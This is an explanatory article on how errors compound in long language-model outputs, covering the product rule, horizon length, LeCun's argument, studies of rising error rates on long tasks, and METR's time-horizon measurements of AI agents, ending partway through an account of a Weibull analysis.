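# Error accumulation in long model outputs and whether emergent abilities are a metric artefact

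## What are compounding errors and emergent abilities?

A large language model learns from a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. It writes an answer in small pieces, each of which depends on the ones before it. An early mistake can therefore spoil everything that follows, and even rare mistakes accumulate if the answer is long enough. Researchers call this *compounding error*. *Emergent abilities* are skills that small models seem to lack entirely and larger ones have, and three-digit addition is the classic example. The two subjects are connected because a test that accepts only a flawless answer can turn gradual improvement on each piece into a sudden jump in the score. Researchers have argued since 2022 over how much of emergence this effect explains.

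### Tokens, steps and scale

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each model has a fixed list of them. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a list of 50,257 tokens, and their 16.2 billion words of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word. To write, the model computes a probability for every token on the list, selects one, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats with the longer text as input. This process, called autoregressive generation, never deletes a token. A model can write that its last line was wrong and start again, but the wrong line stays in the input for everything it writes later.

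A step is one piece of work in a longer task, and is a looser unit than a token. It might be a digit in a sum, a line of reasoning, or a single action by an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a job). Steps and tokens usually differ. A line of reasoning can be fifty tokens long, and replacing a word with a synonym changes a token without making the step wrong.

Step accuracy, or *p*, is the probability that a model gets one step right. Task success is the probability that it gets the whole task right, which requires every step to be right if the task allows no mistakes. A test in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference. The model keeps a running total of numbers that it looks up in a dictionary. If the total is already off by five and the model adds the next number properly, that step counts as correct even though the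 task has failed.

Scale refers to the number of parameters in a model (the numbers that training adjusts), the amount of training data, and the compute, or amount of calculation, used in training. Pre-training is the first stage of training and uses the most compute. In this stage the model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, and the pre-training loss is its average error. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 99% gives 0.01.

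The loss falls smoothly as scale grows. In the 2020 experiments of Kaplan and colleagues, each doubling of the parameters, with enough data, cut it by about 5%. At that rate, halving the loss takes about thirteen doublings, a 9,000-fold increase. Progress has since depended less on size alone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from further training after pre-training and from extra computation while the model answers. The arithmetic below applies to a gain in step accuracy from any of these sources.

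### The product rule

Suppose a task has *n* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *p*. Suppose also that the result of one step has no bearing on the others, and that the model never repairs a mistake. The chance of getting two steps right is then *p* × *p*, the chance of getting three right is *p* × *p* × *p*, and so on up to

task success = *p*ⁿ

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves this formally and also shows that task success is at most *e* to the power −ε*n*, where ε is the error rate per step, 1 − *p*. The quantity ε*n* is the average number of mistakes per attempt, and when errors are rare it almost entirely determines the success rate. Ten steps at 90% accuracy and a hundred steps at 99% both average one mistake per attempt, and 35% and 37% of attempts, respectively, contain no mistakes. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026)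 applies the ten-step case to business documents such as a parts list. If each of ten items is 90% likely to be right, the list has roughly a two-in-three chance of containing an error.

The rule holds if the chance of getting the next step right, given that every earlier step is right, is always *p*. The steps don't have to be fully independent. The chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far, is called the hazard rate, so the rule amounts to assuming a constant hazard rate of 1 − *p*.

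When errors cluster, multiplying step accuracies can give a success rate very different from the true one. A model that misread one question in ten, got every step wrong when it did, and otherwise made no mistakes would have a step accuracy of 90%. It would complete 90% of ten-step tasks, but multiplying would give 35%. Real systems also depart from the rule. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on chains of requests to web services, found pass rates on 20-part chains 33 percentage points above the product of the pass rates for the parts. The rule is therefore a baseline that needs checking before use.

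### Horizon length

The formula also works in reverse. Instead of fixing the length of the task and asking how often the model succeeds, fix the success level *s* and ask how long the task can be. Call that length *H*. Then *p* to the power *H* equals *s*, and taking logarithms of both sides gives *H* × ln *p* = ln *s*, so

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

This is the horizon length, which Sinha and colleagues derive in this way and round up to a whole number of steps. At *s* = 50%, the horizon is about 7 steps for a step accuracy *p* of 0.9, 69 steps for 0.99 and 693 for 0.999. When *p* is close to 1, the formula is nearly 0.69 / (1 − *p*), so cutting the error rate tenfold makes the horizon about ten times longer.

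The effect of an extra percentage point of step accuracy therefore depends on the starting accuracy. Going from 90% to 91% lengthens the horizon by less than one step, while going from 98% to 99% doubles it, from about 34 steps to 69. Requiring better than even odds also makes the horizon much shorter. At 99.9% accuracy per step, a task that has to succeed 99% of the time can be only about ten steps long.

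Sinha and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion from the formula. For the horizon to double five times from one step, step accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. Because each gain is smaller than the last, progress on a short test would appear to slow even as the length of feasible tasks grew exponentially. They note that their assumptions resemble those of Yann LeCun, whose 2023 slides, titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", reached a more pessimistic conclusion. The formula is consistent with both views. Whether long tasks look feasible depends on how far *p* can rise and whether it stays constant over a long task, which it often did not in Sinha and colleagues' measurements.

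Horizon length is measured in steps, unlike the *time horizon* used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents. METR's measure is the working time people need for the tasks an agent is predicted to complete at a chosen success rate.

### Five models and a ten-step problem

If five successive models from the same developer, each better than the last, attempt a ten-step problem, there are two obvious ways to score them. Partial credit rises with each correct part, so a model that gets seven of the ten steps right scores 70%. All-or-nothing scoring gives credit only for a fully correct answer. A common example is exact match, which compares the model's output with the right answer character by character.

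| Model | Step accuracy (average partial credit) | Average mistakes in ten steps | All-or-nothing score | Horizon length at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5 | 0.1% | 1 step |
| B | 80% | 2 | 11% | 4 steps |
| C | 90% | 1 | 35% | 7 steps |
| D | 95% | 0.5 | 60% | 14 steps |
| E | 99% | 0.1 | 90% | 69 steps |

The all-or-nothing column is the step accuracy raised to the tenth power. Both columns score the same answers from the same models. Under partial credit, the successive improvements are 30, 10, 5 and 4 percentage points, so progress appears to be slowing, but under all-or-nothing scoring they are about 11, 24, 25 and 31 points, so it appears to be accelerating.

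Model A gets half of all steps right, but it would most likely score zero on a test of 100 ten-step problems, and a reasonable observer would conclude that it cannot do the task at all. With fifty steps per problem, models A to D all score below 8% and model E scores about 60%, so the apparent breakthrough moves to the end of the series.

### What counts as emergent

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent when small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the small ones. As scale increases, performance stays close to random guessing up to some threshold and then climbs well above it. Random guessing scores 25% on a multiple-choice exam with four options and practically zero on open-ended arithmetic. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) describes the 2022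 definition as the one most used in the academic literature.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) give the best-known figures in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version got it right 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%. Meanwhile, the loss on general text fell smoothly as the models grew, as it usually does. They compare performance on any one task, which is a tiny part of what a model can produce, to the weather on a given day, which is much harder to predict than the average for a season.

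*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) separates two properties that the definition combines. Sharpness means that the ability appears almost at once, and unpredictability means that nobody can tell beforehand at what scale it will appear. Either can occur without the other. The scores in the table's all-or-nothing column rise fairly sharply, but anyone who knew the trend in step accuracy and the number of steps could have calculated them in advance. An ability could also grow gradually and still surprise everyone. Usage varies. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines emergent capabilities as ones that arise unexpectedly and are hard to predict, and does not require them to arrive suddenly.

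Wei and colleagues recount an example of this unpredictability. Even at its largest size, GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the autoregressive training might be the cause, and proposed building a different kind of model. Google's PaLM then beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that change. The threshold also varies between models. On 14 tasks where two models with 137 and 175 billion parameters performed near chance, a 62-billion version of PaLM did better than chance, perhaps because of better training data.

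Schaeffer and colleagues also link emergence to compounding errors. If each step is a single token, step accuracy is roughly *e* to the power of minus the loss on that token, and the chance of getting all *L* tokens of an answer right is roughly the step accuracy to the power *L*. A smooth fall in the loss therefore produces a steep rise in the exact-match score. They acknowledge in a footnote that the tokens are not really independent. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match could make gradual gains look like emergence, though they thought this was at best an incomplete explanation.

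Applying the product rule in reverse to GPT-3's addition results suggests that all-or-nothing scoring might not fully explain the jump. If an answer needs three correct digits, task success of 80%, 8% and under 1% implies accuracy per digit of about 93%, about 43% and under 22%. These per-digit figures are inferred, not measured. The rise from 43% to 93% came with a 13-fold increase in parameters, which on the formula of Kaplan and colleagues would lower the average loss on general text by only about 18%. All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates the jump, but on these numbers accuracy per digit still improved much faster than loss on general text.

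There are three questions to answer, and evidence on one does not settle the others. Do errors in long outputs compound at a constant rate, as the product rule assumes? When an ability seems to appear suddenly, is the jump only in the score, or did something in the model also change quickly? In either case, could researchers have predicted the jump from measurements on smaller models?

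## Do errors in a long output arise at a constant rate?

In most of the tasks where researchers have measured it, the error rate is not constant. On long mechanical tasks it tends to rise, partly because a model's own mistakes make further mistakes more likely. In ordinary prose it may fall, though the case for that is much weaker. This matters because the best-known argument against today's language models assumes a constant rate.

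### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, has presented the argument in talks since 2023. In slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) draws a tree of all the token sequences a model could write, with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. Each new token has a probability *e* of taking the answer out of the smaller tree, so an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, the product rule with tokens as the steps. He concludes that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix the problem. According to PPC Land, he repeated this conclusion at a New York University seminar in September 2025 and proposed his own alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, which predicts abstract representations instead of tokens.

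By this formula, a 500-word answer, which is about 700 tokens long, has an even chance of being correct only if the error rate per token, *e*, is below one in a thousand. For an answer a hundred times longer, *e* must be below one in a hundred thousand.

LeCun's formula assumes that *e* is the same at every token, that errors are independent of one another, and that no later token can repair an error. Independence is a stronger assumption than he needs, since the product rule requires only a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of error at each token given no error so far. The third assumption is partly a matter of definition. Once a token has left the tree of correct answers, no continuation can be correct, because the model cannot delete anything. But if the grader accepts an answer that contains a wrong sum and then corrects it, the wrong sum never left the tree. So *e* is the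 rate of fatal errors, which depends on what the grader accepts and can be far lower than the rate at which a model writes something false.

That leaves constancy. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write the general rule as

task success = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_N)

where λ_t is the hazard rate at step *t*. LeCun's formula is the special case in which every λ is equal. If the rate instead started at one in a thousand and halved every hundred tokens, the model would average only 0.2 fatal errors however long it wrote, and about 82% of answers of any length would be correct. If the rate rose, long answers would be even less reliable than LeCun predicts. The formula can be wrong in either direction.

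According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, and the interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether training might pull a model back towards the truth. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and treats the rest as an empirical question about real systems.

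### Exposure bias and the quadratic bound

An older reason to expect the error rate to rise is *exposure bias*. During pre-training, a model always predicts the next token of text that somebody else wrote. When it answers a question, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes, and its training data contained few examples of how to continue from those mistakes.

The problem of one error leading to more was already known in imitation learning, where a machine learns a task by copying a teacher's recorded actions. For example, a car that has learned from a good driver may drift slightly towards the verge. Because the good driver was never near the verge, the car has no example of how to steer back, and it drifts further. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved an upper bound on such learners' total error that grows with the square of the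 task's length.

The square comes from adding up the mistakes that could result from a first mistake at each step. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε per step while it is in situations the teacher also met, and that after its first mistake it is in unfamiliar situations and, at worst, gets every remaining step wrong. In a task of *T* steps, a first mistake at step 1 then leads to *T* mistakes in total, a first mistake at step 2 to *T* − 1, and so on. Each of these first mistakes has a probability of at most ε, so the expected total is at most ε × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1), or roughly ε*T*²/2. With ε at 0.1%, a learner whose mistakes do not cause others makes 0.1 mistakes in a hundred steps on average, and the worst-case learner makes about 5. Over two hundred steps the figures are 0.2 and about 19.

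Both learners finish a hundred steps without a mistake 90% of the time. The quadratic bound describes the errors that can follow the first mistake, and LeCun's formula describes how long it takes for that mistake to occur. Under all-or-nothing scoring, later errors don't change the score because the task has already failed. They matter when a task tolerates some errors, or when a model could have recovered from one.

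Whether the bound applies to language models depends on how they learn. *Behaviour cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a model only to fit a teacher's recorded actions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) treats next-token prediction as behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, the loss used in pre-training, and argues that errors need not grow with length. The result requires that some model in the family being trained match the true distribution of text exactly. Given enough examples, training then finds a model whose complete answers have almost the same distribution as real ones, and the guarantee has no term for length. On this view, errors grow in practice because of imperfect architectures, data and optimisation, not because of next-token prediction itself.

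No real model exactly reproduces the distribution of all text on the internet. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens when no model in the family being trained matches the target distribution. Even if some model in the family is close to the target, next-token training can return a different one whose error (the squared distance between its distribution of whole answers and the target's) grows in proportion to length. They proved that every training objective that sums a loss over tokens has this weakness. Other methods avoid it in principle. But for a simplified class of models, and under a standard cryptographic assumption, Rohatgi and colleagues showed that no efficient algorithm can come close to removing the dependence on length.

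So the theory does not show that long outputs are doomed. Writing one token at a time does not by itself make errors multiply, although doing so with an imperfect model can.

### Three dull tasks

The success rate falls with length even when the error rate is constant, so a falling success rate does not show that the error rate is rising. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), for instance, reports that models' accuracy in carrying out arithmetic procedures dropped by about 43 points on average between 5-step and 95-step procedures. A constant step accuracy of 99.35% would produce a drop of the same size, from 97% to 54%. The shape of the curve of accuracy against length distinguishes a constant error rate from a rising one.

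Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, measured that shape on three tasks with exactly one right answer. The tasks were replacing every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet, adding two long integers, and multiplying Pauli strings, which are rows of symbols from quantum mechanics that combine position by position, with an overall factor to keep track of. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, xAI's Grok 4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, though not every model on every task. None had a calculator or could run code. At each length, the researchers usually set a hundred new problems and counted the answers that were right in every position.

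The horizon formula implies that, at a constant error rate, success falls from 80% to 20% over a stretch exactly twice as long as the 50% horizon, whatever the rate is. A model that solves half of all 100-letter problems should therefore go from 80% at 32 letters to 20% at 232, a stretch of 200 letters. Across the 19 curves that Hou and colleagues measured, the stretch was between 0.61 and 1.55 times the 50% horizon, which would be 61 to 155 letters for the same model. They rejected the constant-rate law on all 19 curves, by wide margins. The 50% horizon ranged from 7 to 344 steps, depending on the model and the task.

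Hou and colleagues found curves that steepen as length increases, and differences in difficulty between problems cannot explain this. If each problem had its own constant error rate, high for some and low for others, the hard problems would fail early, the easy ones would survive, and the combined curve would flatten with length.

They summarise the steepening with the formula

success = exp(−β₀ × *N* × αᴺ⁻¹)

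in which β₀ is the error rate on a single step and α is the factor by which the effective error rate grows with each extra step. When α is 1, this is the constant-rate law. The fitted values ran from 1.003 to 1.10. Even a value of 1.01 multiplies the error rate by 2.7 over a hundred steps. The exact formula should not be taken too seriously, since a different curve, the stretched exponential, fitted best on 14 of the 19 sets of results. That the curves are steeper than a constant rate allows is much better established than their exact form.

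A second check is to split each problem into parts. If the error rate were constant, doing a 100-step problem as two 50-step problems wouldn't change the chance of success, because *p*⁵⁰ × *p*⁵⁰ is *p*¹⁰⁰. But on Pauli strings, splitting each problem in two raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's 50% length from about 80 positions to 136, and splitting it in three raised it to 155. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained less, because it often made mistakes when it put the pieces back together.

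Hou and colleagues varied the length of the whole problem, so their curves show that the average error rate per step is higher in longer problems. The curves do not show whether the model gets worse towards the end of a long problem or is worse throughout. The model also answered ten problems in a single reply, so a 100-letter problem was part of a 1,000-letter task. These lengths are tiny compared with the models' context windows, so running out of context is not a plausible explanation for the errors. Hou and colleagues offer an analogy with disordered magnets, in which every position interferes with every other, but they assumed that this interference grows and say that the mechanism remains open.

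### Planting mistakes in the history

Sinha and colleagues used the running-total task described earlier to see how the error rate changes within a single run. They gave the model a dictionary that assigns five-letter words whole-number values between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word and had to reply with only the new total. Since the prompt included both the plan and the knowledge it needed, the model just had to look up each word, add its value and keep going.

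Apart from two small models with 4 billion parameters, the models tested handled the first turn almost perfectly, but they deteriorated quickly after that. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba and the best performer in this test, fell below 50% task success within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the conversation went on, even though a correct update to a wrong total still counted as correct.

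As a conversation continues, the input gets longer, which models handle less well, and it contains more of the model's own errors. To separate these two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowered their accuracy. This drop was smaller in bigger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed close to perfect. When the history contained planted errors, every one of these models did worse on the next sum as the number of errors rose, and extra size did not help. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They attribute this to pre-training, which teaches a model to produce the most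 likely continuation of its context, and the most likely continuation of a list of wrong totals may well be another wrong total. The same tendency is useful when the earlier examples are good, since it lets a model pick up a task from a few demonstrations.

This evidence is convincing because the errors were planted. In ordinary records, runs with an early error also tend to have more errors later, but that might only mean that some problems are harder. Wang and colleagues raise this objection to most of the evidence that errors lead to more errors in AI agents, and they consider the planted histories the closest thing to a real intervention. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three tests of agents and judged that between 20% and 48% of them, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. They concede that judging single steps in such tasks is subjective.

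Thinking models, which write out reasoning before they answer, avoided this problem. With thinking switched on, versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the history was error-free or entirely wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Thinking models have had extra training that rewards right answers, which may weaken the habit of continuing a pattern. The reasoning from earlier turns also drops out of the conversation, so the model treats each turn more or less afresh. Its written reasoning did not refer to its earlier totals, which it did not need because it could still see all the earlier words and add them up again. The second reason has some independent support, because a model without thinking also stayed accurate for longer when it could see only the most recent turns.

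Thinking made an even bigger difference when the model received all its words at once. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without any written reasoning, even the largest models managed no more than about six words. With thinking, the figures in 2025 were:

| Model | Steps in a single turn at 80% success | Implied errors per step if the rate is constant |
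|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column uses the product rule to work back from overall success to a per-step rate, which should not be used to predict success at other lengths. At a constant rate, GPT-5 would reach 50% success at about 6,800 steps, but if its curve steepens the way Hou and colleagues' curves do, the real figure is lower. Adding up a list is also easier than a task that must be done in order, because a model could in theory learn to add the numbers in parallel. These models are more than a year old and their successors may do much better, so the figures are best read as a comparison of models in 2025.

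### Different steps fail at different rates

A task's overall error rate can hide very different rates for its parts. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a 400-step bookkeeping task with thinking turned off. At each step the model had to increase a counter by one, add two numbers, copy some text, and flag any record whose code had appeared before. Serval scored each part separately over 20 runs.

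The counter never went wrong in 8,000 steps, and processing the current record failed on about 0.4% to 0.5% of steps throughout. Only the recognition of repeats got clearly worse, with errors rising from 0.19% of steps in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Repeats that came 5 or 40 steps after the original were no harder to catch late in the run than early on. The extra errors came from repeats of records 150 or 300 steps back, which could only occur late, and from false alarms on new records, which rose from 1 in the first half to 39 in the second. The task had become harder because there was more to remember. Someone who measured only the overall success rate would have seen a rising hazard and might have blamed it on length or self-conditioning.

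The model that had counted perfectly failed in all 20 runs when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each step. In another experiment, Serval changed the count in the model's own history to ten more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false number, adding one each time, and never returned to the true count. Every later total was wrong even though each update was correct, so an early mistake can ruin a long task without raising the error rate per step. This fits LeCun's third assumption exactly. An accurate reminder of the count before each message corrected the model within a step or two.

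*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) seems to offer evidence on the other side. Pai and Xian had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, compute MD5, a standard function that turns any text into a fixed-length code. The model had to make 196 tool calls in order and carry four large numbers exactly from each call to the next. It produced the right code in 21 of 34 completed runs (62%) on one hosting service. If each call were 99% accurate, the product rule would predict about 14%. Pai and Xian conclude that there is no fundamental barrier.

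They are right that the task is feasible, but the result is consistent with the product rule. A success rate of 62% over 196 steps is what a constant step accuracy of 99.75% would give, so the 99% guess was too low for this model. The 62% also counts only completed runs, which favours the model, because another 71 runs on the same service never produced a code. Some of those were development runs that the researchers cut short, but if all 71 count as failures, the success rate is 20%.

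The failures clustered at the start of the task and at one later point, whereas a constant hazard rate would have spread them evenly. Nearly half of the 71 unfinished runs stopped within the first 24 calls. In seven long runs the model skipped the same eight rounds of the calculation, 40 to 47, and none of the successful runs had that gap. The success rate also collapsed when the software removed the model's earlier reasoning between turns, although a shorter history helped in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task. The error rate therefore depends on both the model and what the software keeps in its context.

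### Do only a few tokens matter?

All of these tasks are unforgiving, in that every letter, digit or count has to be right. Most writing is different. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that LeCun's formula fails for ordinary text because it treats all tokens alike. A few *key tokens* carry the facts, the logic and the changes of direction. The rest are largely fixed by grammar and by what has gone before, and they get easier as the text grows longer. With *k* key tokens among *n*, the formula becomes

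P(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*_key)ᵏ × (1 − *e*_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where *e*_key is the error rate on key tokens and *e*_non is the much smaller rate on the others. They put the share of key tokens at 5% to 10%, citing among other things a measurement that about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context.

The decisive question is how *k* grows. Take a text with 90 key tokens in its first 1,000, a 1% error rate on each of them and none on the rest. The chance of a flawless 1,000 tokens is then 40%, compared with 0.004% if every token were key. Over 10,000 tokens the outcome depends almost entirely on the assumption about growth:

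| Growth of key tokens | Key tokens in 10,000 | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed 9% of the text | 900 | 0.01% |
| With the square root of length | 285 | 6% |
| With the logarithm of length | 120 | 30% |
| Stops at 90 | 90 | 40% |

Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, as in the lower rows, because even a book works within a limited frame of knowledge and needs only a limited number of critical decisions. They may be right, but the evidence they cite measures key tokens as a share of the text. A fixed share leads to the top row, where success still decays exponentially, though about eleven times more slowly.

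The other weakness, which they acknowledge, is that no one has measured *k*, *e*_key and *e*_non together on a single benchmark, so the decay curves are arguments from supporting evidence, not fits to data. Much of that evidence shows that a model can ignore most of a long input and still predict well, but it doesn't show how many tokens in its own output a model can get wrong without ruining the result. For example, a misplaced minus sign can ruin a calculation even if it doesn't depend on any distant text.

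The disagreement with Hou and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because every position in letter replacement is a key token, so *k* equals *n* and the two-rate formula reduces to LeCun's. That formula predicts a constant error rate, but Hou and colleagues found that errors accumulate faster than that. Something besides the number of key tokens must therefore affect the error rate, at least in that kind of task.

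Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, links the speed of decay to how strongly the parts of an output depend on one another. If each part depends only on its neighbours, as Majumdar takes to be the case for code, error accumulation has an upper limit. If every part depends on every other, as in free-form writing, it has a lower limit, so some accumulation is unavoidable. This is hard to reconcile with Arbuzov and colleagues, who treat free text as more tolerant of errors. It does not obviously fit the letter task either, where no letter depends on any other but accuracy still fell faster than a constant error rate allows. A direct test would count the critical tokens in outputs of several lengths and record how often a model gets them wrong. Arbuzov and colleagues leave the first measurement, how *k* grows on a fixed benchmark, to future work.

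## Do AI agents have a half-life on long tasks?

AI agents do more varied work than shifting letters or keeping running totals. They may debug a program or train a small model, and they can run code and read the results as they go. On this kind of work, success falls with task length more slowly than a constant error rate predicts, whereas it fell faster in the single outputs that Hou and colleagues tested. Much of the difference may come from mixing easy and hard tasks, which slows the overall decline even if the error rate is constant within every task.

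### Human time as a measure of length

A debugging job, unlike a letter-shifting problem, has no obvious number of steps, so in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured a task's length by how long people take to complete it. METR still uses the 50% time horizon they introduced.

METR's suite grew to 228 tasks in early 2026, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, asks them to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate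 instead. Each agent attempts every task, usually six to eight times.

For each model, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results. Written without logarithms, the formula is

success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵝ)

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls with length. When *t* equals *h*, success is one half. The 80% horizon is *h* multiplied by ¼ to the power 1/β. With a β of 1 it is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and a shallower curve moves the two further apart.

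A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for 12 hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people who were timed had little background on each task, like a new hire, so an experienced employee might need less time. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because METR counts only work that can't be trivially split up.

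### Horizons from 2023 to 2026

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

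The first four rows come from a recalculation that METR published in early 2026, and the last from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites the news site The Decoder. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake, lowering the figures for recent models by up to 20%. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour.

From 2019 to 2025 the 50% horizon doubled every 196 days on average. Counting only models released since 2023, it doubled every 131 days, and since 2024 every 89 days. These numbers depend on the choice of tasks, and METR's earlier task set gave 165 and 109 days for the same two periods. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for failed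 human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so the growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves.

The last model METR added to this series was Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026. At the same time, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30 hours. Most of the human times for the long tasks are also estimates, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

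In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes an updated plot with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse at work that takes judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, though they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The horizons in the table come from tasks that a program can mark and may overstate what agents can do on other tasks.

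### Ord's proposal

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, asked why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't do a sixteen-hour one, which might be just two eight-hour tasks in a row. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, answered with the product rule, treating each minute of human time as a step. At a constant hazard rate, an agent's success rate halves each time the task grows by a fixed length *H*:

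success = ½ to the power *t*/*H*

Radioactive substances decay in the same way, and the agent's half-life, *H*, is also its 50% time horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's work.

The formula gives the horizon at any success rate from one measured number. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If an agent completes half of all one-day tasks today and horizons double every seven months, as they did in METR's first results, its successors will complete 99% of those tasks about four years from now.

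Ord fitted this curve to METR's results for six agents and found that it matched them about as well as the logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two, though he made no formal comparison. In its announcement, also titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR similarly observed that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

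Two results fitted less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of a quarter instead of a third, which Ord put down to noise. The people in METR's study were further off. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and still more than 20% of the 12-hour ones. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant rate predicts 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which is the prediction for six hours, so the gap was larger than he thought.)

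### Hamilton's analysis and the retraction

Ord withdrew the proposal in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. The curve is the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long things last:

success = exp(−(*t* / λ)ᵏ)

Here λ sets the time scale and *k* determines how the hazard rate changes over time. If *k* is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If *k* is above 1, the hazard rate rises, as it does for a machine that wears out, and if *k* is below 1, it falls.

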